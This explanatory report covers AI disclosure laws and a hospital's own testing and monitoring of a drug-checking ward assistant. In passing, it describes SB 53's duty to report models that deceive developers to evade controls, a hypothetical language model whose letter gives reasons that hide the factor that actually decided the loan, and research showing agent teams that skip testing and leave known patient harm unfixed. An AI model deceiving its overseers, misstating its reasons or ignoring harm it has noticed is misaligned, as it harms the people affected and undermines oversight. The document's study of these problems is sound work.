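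California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version of the New York act on 27 March 2026. She had complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

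| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to control systemic risk | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety framework and other risk documents |
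| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company above the threshold, so the American fines alone are unlikely to deter them. The duty to publish may matter more, because California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor can compare what a company publishes with its internal records. Companies may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

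SB 53 also requires developers to report some actual model behaviour. A developer must tell the state if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so separate incidents that each harmed one patient would not count, however many there were.

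*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules, so New York could end up requiring more than its statute does. For now, the duties Davis Polk lists are to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents. Only the incident reports necessarily concern something a model did.

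### High-risk uses in Europe

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses are much closer to what a hospital or bank needs, but almost none of them apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have started. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates:

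| Rules apply from | Kind of system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone systems that the Act lists by use | Credit scoring of individuals, pricing of life and health insurance, eligibility for public benefits and healthcare, emergency triage, hiring, help for judges in applying the law |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that already come under EU safety law and need an outside assessment | Medical devices, lifts, toys |

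Our ward assistant might be high-risk in some functions and not in others. Software that flags drug conflicts informs treatment, so it is probably a medical device under EU law, and the 2028 date would apply to it. Software that only drafts a summary may not be high-risk at all. Systems already on the market when the rules start will also be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by a final deadline.

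Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that talk to people have had to design them so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. Diep found that models given a human career often failed to acknowledge being an AI when asked about their expertise. A clinic could arguably comply by putting a notice above the chat window, even if the model claimed to have completed a medical residency.

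#### What the instructions must contain

Article 13 is the most promising of the postponed rules because it requires performance figures. Whoever puts a high-risk system on the market must supply instructions that state its accuracy, the metric used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. If they showed that most of the assistant's errors involve patients with kidney disease, a doctor would know to check drafts about those patients.

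How much she learns depends on how strictly regulators read "where appropriate". The provider chooses the metric, within any existing standards, and assesses its own compliance for most stand-alone uses. Its tests can't cover every hospital's standing instructions. Article 13 will therefore produce evidence about behaviour, but most of it will come from the provider and describe the system as the provider configured it.

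#### Oversight, logs and accidents

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak protection, since even the doctors in Lahore who had AI training did much worse when the AI's advice contained errors. If regulators interpret "effectively" strictly, providers would have to show by experiment that overseers catch mistakes. Otherwise, a training certificate and an override button may be enough.

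Deployers will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A log can show that staff overrode 4% of recommendations, but the Act doesn't require the hospital to calculate or publish that figure. A log of what the assistant flagged also won't show what the assistant missed until someone compares the log with the patients' records.

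Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days after a death. If the AI is in a medical device, they report harm to health through the existing system for devices instead. Under either system, someone must first connect the harm to the software. If an AI assistant misses an allergy and the doctor signs its draft, the records may show only a prescribing error by the doctor.

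Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the stand-alone uses on the Act's list, such as deciding whether to refuse someone a loan, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a product, such as a diagnostic device that harms a patient.

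### Medicine in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, does not treat all medical software as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for professionals falls outside its oversight. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
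- It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a professional and does not replace or direct their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

American law therefore has no general rule that a clinician must be able to review the basis of an AI system's recommendation. Reviewability is one of the conditions for staying outside device regulation. A company that can't or won't meet it may still sell its product as a regulated device.

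The FDA recommends that, to meet the last condition, the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also identify missing or uncertain information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may be exempt, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the agency for still not explaining when a decision counts as time-critical and for its silence on AI.

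The ward assistant may be exempt, because the FDA's examples of exempt functions include drug-allergy warnings and help with assembling discharge papers. But the examples involve identifiable sources, such as a drug's approved label, and a general language model has also learned from a vast amount of unverified text. It is unclear whether looking up the hospital's reference list solves that problem.

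A language model can also give a doctor a basis to review that differs from how it actually reached its answer. She can still use that basis to check the dose, which is presumably what matters most to the FDA. But when the model fails to flag a conflict, she has nothing to review, even though the FDA's own description of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared.

Under the exemption, the public loses two protections. The maker of a device has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective, and report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused. Makers of exempt software have to do neither, on the assumption that clinicians will do the checking. That assumption is doubtful, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment don't seem to have checked the model's reasoning closely. But fully regulating every drug-interaction checker as a device would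 be slow and expensive, and might leave some hospitals without one.

For AI that is a device, the FDA's January 2025 draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* includes advice on transparency and an example of a *model card*, a short standard summary of a model's purpose and performance. Like the exemption guidance, it is a set of recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can have a plan for future changes approved in advance, with performance requirements, and then make those changes without a new application as long as the device remains safe and effective. Such a plan could keep test results from going out of date at every update, if somebody measures the performance each time.

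#### The label that hospitals are about to lose

Since January 2025, another federal rule has required a kind of model card for software that is never submitted to the FDA. Certified health-record systems that offer a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, must show users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, how its developer validated it and how well it performs.

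The requirement is about to end. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing it in December 2025 and finalised the removal in October 2026, in a rule called HTI-5. The rule's main effective date is 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep the attributes up to date.

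Officials argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. They are probably right about clinicians, but most commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the labels' actual readers were hospital safety and purchasing teams. A committee deciding whether to buy a tool has time to study how it was validated, unlike a doctor on a night shift.

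The argument that the FDA will take care of it is weak because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review. The claimed saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, which drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises 7, so the label accounts for only part of it. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group probably has the bargaining power to get it, but a rural clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

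In WISeR, an American pilot scheme, Medicare (the federal health insurance programme for older people) uses AI vendors to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the scheme through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate after human review was 84%. If the reviewers withdrew none of the AI's approvals, they approved about 58% of the requests it had not approved (22 of every 38).

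Those two percentages reveal more about the system's behaviour than a page of source attributes might. They show how often review changed the outcome of real decisions that matter to patients, though not who was right in each case. They became public because somebody sued for records the government had kept, not because a disclosure rule required it.

### Banks and the refused loan

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their fairly demanding guidance on mathematical models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes the new version, under which banks should validate their models, monitor them and compare predictions with outcomes. These activities produce evidence about how the models behave. But the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, and banks won't face supervisory criticism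 for ignoring it. It is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring formula but not a language model that replaces it. The regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Until they issue something new, the bank is still responsible for the model's mistakes under general banking and consumer law, but this guidance offers no method for finding them.

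The duty to give reasons for refusing credit covers decisions made with language models, because it applies however the lender makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender must notify a refused applicant, usually within 30 days, and either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The regulation's official commentary in effect requires a faithful explanation, since the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

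Lenders could comply quite easily when they used scorecards, because the reasons for a refusal came straight from the calculation. Suppose a formula awards up to 60 points for income, 80 for credit history and 30 for time in the current job, and an applicant gets 40, 20 and 25. She has lost 20, 60 and 5 points, so the main reasons for refusing her are her credit history and then her income. The commentary suggests comparing her with other applicants rather than with the maximum, but the idea is the same.

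Suppose a bank gives the whole file to a language model. The model reads the application, a year of bank statements and the branch's notes, recommends refusal and drafts the letter. It gives two reasons: the applicant's income is too low for the amount she requested, and she hasn't been in her job long. Both are standard reasons on the regulation's sample form, and both fit her file. A loan officer reads the letter, finds it sensible and sends it.

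A sceptical employee then reruns the application with one or two details changed, 20 times for each version. These results are invented, but the test is easy to run:

| Version of the application | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 18 |
| Income a third higher | 17 |
| Three more years in the job | 18 |
| Both of these changes | 17 |
| Same finances, address in a richer district | 4 |

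The address affected the decision far more than the two stated reasons, which made almost no difference. The letter has the right form but leaves out the factor that mattered most. The address may also be a proxy for race, which the law forbids lenders to consider. Nobody could discover this by reading the letter, and an examiner who compared it with the file would only confirm that the applicant had a modest income and a recent job. The applicant might spend a year earning more, then reapply and still be refused.

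If the bank argued that the model "considered" her income because the figure was in its context, anything in the file could count as a reason, and the word "actually" in the commentary would add nothing. The bank could more reasonably object that 20 runs with a few changes don't settle what the model relied on, since doubling her income might have changed the answer. But the bank sent the letter without running any test. In the hint tests, models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers, so a bank has little excuse for assuming that the drafted reasons are the real ones.

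European law has come closer to requiring the employee's test. Credit scoring will be a high-risk use from December 2027, when the right to an explanation under Article 86 should start to matter in practice. Data protection law already applies. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in such cases are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It suggested that telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A bank can measure this by changing the data and counting how often the result changes, whereas the model's own account of its reasons would not be reliable.

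### Whether disclosure duties help

Supporters of disclosure duties expect them to make products comparable. That works only if vendors run the same test. Suppose that assistant A is right on 98% of simple cases and 70% of complicated ones, while assistant B manages 97% and 80%. If each vendor picks its own mix of cases, A can report the higher accuracy and still be worse for the hospital:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
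|---|---|---|
| Share of complicated cases in the vendor's test | 5% | 30% |
| Accuracy the vendor reports | 96.6% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy on a ward with 20% complicated cases | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Both vendors would have told the truth. A rule requiring them to report simple and complicated cases separately would let the hospital do this calculation for its own mix of cases. Technical standards could specify such details, but the European standards for high-risk systems were running late. That delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the postponement.

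The case for accountability is stronger because it doesn't depend on many people reading the disclosures. A vendor that states an accuracy figure in its instructions gives customers, courts and regulators a claim to test. If the product performs much worse, the vendor can't easily say it promised nothing. Precise claims are therefore riskier than vague ones, so companies will prefer to disclose processes and policies unless the rule requires numbers.

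Disclosure can become box-ticking, as it did with the refused loan, but it may be possible to fix the duty without abolishing it. If nobody reads a label at the bedside, it can go to the purchasing committee instead. Lenders can be required to keep evidence for the reasons in their letters when nobody can otherwise tell whether those reasons are true. Both changes cost money, and the same paperwork can burden a firm with ten employees much more than a large one. That is a good argument for the revenue thresholds in California and New York. It is a weaker argument for drug-checking tools, because a small vendor's mistake is just as dangerous to the patient.

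The other standard objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This objection is strongest against publishing source code, weights or training data, but those wouldn't show how often a ward assistant misses an allergy. An error rate gives competitors little to copy, although it may embarrass the vendor. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice also held that trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that relies on them must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against that of the person seeking the explanation.

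AI products are sold in many countries, so hospitals in a country with weak disclosure rules can get less information about the same product than hospitals elsewhere. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office in November 2026, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will seek agreement on during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but it isn't yet binding. Its value to a hospital would depend on whether the disclosures included incident counts that hospitals in different countries could add together.

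## What a deploying organisation can check for itself

Even complete disclosure describes the system the vendor tested, which differs slightly from the one a hospital uses. The hospital writes its own standing instructions, connects its own records and tools, and may be running a later version of the model. Published studies often don't say which version they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 35 of 131 studies of AI products that read images of the eye stated the version. Tests can also leave out information that the hospital's system would have. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, ChatGPT-5 received the medication lists of intensive-care patients but not their kidney function, weight or doses, all of which can affect how dangerous an interaction is.

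### One chatbot, two routes

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's reporting on the October results. Overall, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Microsoft Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

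Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had done part of the work through its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to connect to Claude. The testers said they had found Claude's answers through the interface comparable to its answers on the web, but they made that comparison internally, so outsiders can't check it. Both sides could be right, because a safeguard might change the answers to a few questions without changing the overall error rate much. The product was also changing. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, describes how the company had been strengthening its election safeguards.

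For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, tested the default models in consumer chatbots. It classed 12% of answers to general questions in English as inaccurate or outdated, which is close to the other testers' 13.9%. But ISD treated all of these answers as potentially misleading, while the other testers thought fewer than half of their errors were. The difference between the two "misleading" rates, 12% and 5.9%, might just reflect two ways of counting.

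A hospital's software usually reaches the model through the developer interface, as the testers whom Anthropic criticised did, so the consumer app's safeguards may not apply. The only way to be sure is to test the assistant exactly as staff will use it.

### Several agents in place of one

A vendor might also rebuild the assistant as a team of agents, with one reading the notes, another checking the drugs and another writing the summary. Tests of the model working alone may then be a poor guide to how the team behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming job among eight coders. The single agents and the teams ran on the same Claude model.

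In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. The test included 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of those 28 to reach 95%. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

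With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams of agents than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another job, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A hospital therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on a different job.

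Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the recommender less well.

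Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the system. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on goals that could not both be met, so the gap on a hospital ward might be much smaller or larger. Still, a hospital that buys a team of agents should test the assembled system, because each agent can do its own part correctly while none checks the whole.

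### The contract in numbers

Under its contract, the ward assistant was to flag every drug conflict on the hospital's reference list. No test can confirm that it never misses one, so the hospital has to specify how many failures it will tolerate. The hospital discharges 50,000 adults a year, and 20,000 of them have at least one listed conflict (all figures for this hospital are invented).

| Claim | Tolerated failures | How the hospital counts them |
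|---|---|---|
| The assistant flags listed drug conflicts | 1% of records with a conflict | A pharmacist reads the record before seeing the draft |
| Every diagnosis, drug and dose has a source in the record | 1 draft in 200 | A pharmacist traces each item to its source |
| It marks gaps without filling them | 5% of known gaps | Staff delete entries from old records and rerun them |
| It raises few false alarms | 1 in 10 records without a conflict | As for missed conflicts |
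| It drafts only for adult inpatients | None | Software blocks other patients and logs any attempt |

The wording of a claim matters as much as the limit. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an open OpenAI model found medication problems in the records of 277 real patients. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, a sensitivity of 100%. But it got all the problems and the proposed remedy right for only 46.9% of patients, mostly because of errors about the patient's circumstances rather than gaps in drug knowledge. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 100%. The hospital should therefore word its claim so that the assistant must name the right conflict, not just warn that something is wrong.

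Normand and colleagues relied on one clinician to grade the model's answers. Seeing an answer can bias a reviewer towards agreeing with it, so the hospital's pharmacists read each record before seeing the model's answer.

### Past patients

A pharmacist reads the records of 2,500 random discharges from the previous year and finds 1,000 with a listed conflict. At ten minutes a record, this takes 417 hours. Searching the database for coded allergies would be quicker but would miss patients whose allergies appear only in the notes. A second pharmacist rereads 500 of the records to check how often the two disagree, which brings the total to 500 hours.

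The assistant passes if it misses at most 4 of the 1,000 conflicts. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would pass only about 3% of the time. By the 3/n rule, 300 records with no misses would support the same 1% limit with much less work. But a single miss fails the shorter test, so an assistant with a true miss rate of 0.2% would fail it 45% of the time, compared with 5% for the longer test.

The assistant misses three and passes. The hospital also tries it on 100 fictitious records in which the allergy appears only in a note of a phone call or under an old brand name, and it misses nine. The software turns out to give the model only the 30 most recent notes. The vendor fixes this. The hospital then repeats the main test and writes 100 new difficult records, because a fix may work only on the cases that prompted it. This time the assistant misses none, although its true miss rate on such records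 could still be as high as 3%.

### A silent trial

Old records can't show whether the live system works. For example, the drug list might reach the assistant an hour after it writes the draft. The hospital therefore runs a silent trial, in which the assistant works on current patients but nobody treating them sees its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS chest X-ray service that began with a silent trial and used the results to adjust its settings and prepare its safety case. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, who leads a project on silent trials, wants them to become mandatory for medical AI. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that formal guidance on how to run them is still missing.

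For eight weeks, doctors at our hospital write their summaries as usual while the assistant drafts its own. Pharmacists then spend 167 hours reading a random 1,000 of the records, 400 of which contain a conflict:

| Who missed the conflict | Out of 400 | Per year at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the assistant | 12 | 600 |
| The assistant | 3 | 150 |
| Both | 1 | 50 |

The 1% limit now looks sensible, because doctors on their own miss 3%. If doctors keep checking as carefully as before and act on every correct flag, only the conflicts that both they and the system miss will reach patients, about 50 a year. If they stop checking, 150 will. The estimate of 50 is projected from a single case, so the true number could easily be more than 200. Still, there is some evidence that two imperfect checks beat one. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription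 Review* cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which a language model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

The trial can't show whether doctors will keep checking, because they haven't seen the drafts. It also can't show whether they will heed the flags, which matters because the clinical officers in Nairobi often disregarded sound advice. A pharmacist who finds a dangerous conflict that the doctor missed has to break the silence and tell the ward at once, even though this spoils the comparison for that patient.

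### Referrals, logs and samples

Once the assistant is in use, a doctor still reads and signs every draft, and a pharmacist also checks the riskiest ones. The hospital has enough pharmacists to check 5,000 drafts a year, a tenth of the total, which takes 833 hours. Half of these checks go to the drafts with the lowest confidence. In the silent trial, 5% of drafts had confidence below 80%, so the hospital sets the threshold at 80%. Under the earlier rule for setting thresholds, this means counting an error as no worse than five reviews, which is surely too low for a dangerous drug conflict, even with a doctor reading the draft. The hospital should record that staffing determined the threshold, because it could instead use the assistant on fewer wards.

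The other half go to drafts that simple rules pick out, since the assistant may be confident about a record even when it has missed a crucial note. One rule selects the draft for any patient whose allergy list is empty but whose notes contain words such as "allergic" or "rash".

The hospital logs the records and instructions the assistant received, the model version, the draft, and every change the doctor made. Stanford's hospitals, which built their own assistant, route all requests to language models through one gateway. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe Secure Medical AI Platform* explains that this puts logging and monitoring in one place. Logs can reveal some faults without anyone reading a draft. For example, if the share of patients with an empty allergy list jumps overnight from 20% to 60%, a data connection has probably broken.

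Overrides are harder to interpret. A fall in the share of flags that doctors dismiss could mean that the assistant has improved or that doctors have stopped reading the flags. Doctors also can't override an error they don't notice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations at the same Kenyan clinic network that later hosted the trial with the coloured lights. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them. Clinicians followed that advice fully or partly in 67 cases and ignored it in 48, so a clinic that examined only rejected advice would have found at most 42% of these cases. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result, and many of the cases that reviewers rated most serious were judgement calls.

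The hospital therefore needs to look at drafts that nobody complained about. Each week a pharmacist rereads 60 randomly chosen signed drafts, most of which the doctor will have accepted unchanged. This takes ten hours a week. Such checks mainly require people's time. Running the model on all 1,469 Kenyan consultations cost $7.81, but reviewing them took 30 specially recruited doctors.

### When to stop, and what to do about updates

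At sixty drafts a week, the hospital gets about 96 records with a conflict every four weeks. It suspends the assistant if it missed the conflict in four or more of them. At a true miss rate of 1%, this would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of four-week periods. If the rate had risen to 5%, the chance of suspension within the first period would be about 71%. One named pharmacist has the authority to stop the assistant, so that nobody assumes somebody else will. The hospital also keeps its old drug-checking software running so doctors have a backup.

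At a 5% miss rate, though, the assistant would miss about 77 conflicts in those four weeks. Sampling is too slow to protect patients from a bad update, so the hospital has to catch it before it reaches the ward. The hospital's purchase agreement requires 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the vendor's instructions or the way the software selects documents. The hospital applies the same rule to its staff's edits to the standing instructions.

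A retest takes much less time than the original test. The pharmacists' answers already exist, so software can compare the new version's flags with them, and a person reads only the records where the result has changed. Reading 60 such records would take ten hours. Records from the weekly samples can gradually replace the old test cases, which stops the vendor from tuning the assistant to a fixed set.

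Some hospitals won't have the bargaining power to get notice of changes from a vendor. The Dutch hospital in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* could not choose which model its record system's summary tool used. A hospital in that position can run the same 50 records through its system every night and compare the flags with the previous night's. If one or two flags usually differ and suddenly nine do, something has changed, even if the vendor hasn't reported it.

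### What Stanford measured

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire AI models in practice. Stanford's hospitals are an exception. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets staff ask a language model about a patient's whole record and also performs seven fixed tasks, such as finding patients suitable for transfer.

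For fixed tasks, Stanford does much of what our hospital does. Clinicians label a test set for each new task, and the team reruns the test whenever a model is updated or withdrawn. The team also periodically extracts some test patients' records again to detect broken data connections. Local testing was useful even within one institution. In early pilots, two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight of those written for nurses at the end of a shift.

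Open-ended questions are harder to monitor because nobody knows in advance what staff will ask. Between September and December 2025, the Stanford team sampled 10% of conversations and used software to compare the 719 summaries they contained with the patients' records. The average summary contained 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had one or none. Our hospital's limit of one faulty draft in 200 looks very ambitious by comparison, although the team counted errors of every kind, including mistakes about the order of events and who did what.

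Stanford deserves credit for publishing these numbers, but they don't cover omissions, which have troubled our ward from the start. A summary can leave out a penicillin allergy without making an unsupported claim. To find the omission, somebody has to read the record and work out what the summary should have included.

*Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot and colleagues, reports that the team behind a hospital's assistant couldn't rely on complaints either, since only about 5% of users gave feedback and two-thirds of that was positive. Staff also sent less feedback once the assistant had moved from pilot to routine use.

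### What a small hospital can't afford

Our hospital's checks take about 2,000 hours in the first full year, or a little more than one full-time pharmacist:

| Check (invented figures) | Pharmacist hours |
|---|---|
| Labelling past records | 500, once |
| Silent trial | 167, once |
| Referred drafts | 833 a year |
| Weekly samples | 520 a year |
| Retest | 10 per update |

A large hospital can probably find 500 hours for labelling. But the size of a test depends on the miss rate the hospital wants to rule out, not on how many patients it has. A hospital with 2,000 discharges a year would need the same 500 hours, which is 25 times as much per patient. At 800 conflicts a year, it would also need 15 months of records to find 1,000. And it is unlikely to have anything like Stanford's team of engineers, data scientists and clinicians, whose ChatEHR paper has more than fifty authors.

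Small hospitals could pool their records, or pay an independent assurance laboratory to run one large test of each version of a product. A laboratory could also demand notice of changes on behalf of hundreds of customers. For rare faults, shared testing may be the only realistic option, because a small hospital will never see enough cases to measure them.

Such a laboratory would test a standard installation, which may differ from a hospital's own. If a small hospital's allergy list never reaches the assistant, a perfect laboratory score is worthless there. Shared tests may also leave out tasks that staff do. Stanford used MedHELM, a set of 37 medical benchmarks, to help choose its models, but only ten of the twenty most common tasks in ChatEHR matched a task that MedHELM covers. Vendors could also pick a lenient laboratory, as they can with other auditors, and every customer relying on it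 would miss the same problems.

A certificate can also cover less than buyers assume. Researchers found that only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

A small hospital should therefore leave testing for rare faults to the laboratory and check for obvious ones itself. Its staff could read 150 past records in 25 hours and would find about 60 conflicts. If the assistant flags all of them, its miss rate at that hospital is probably below 5%. That limit is far too loose to show whether the assistant is safe, but the check would reveal a disconnected allergy list on the first morning.
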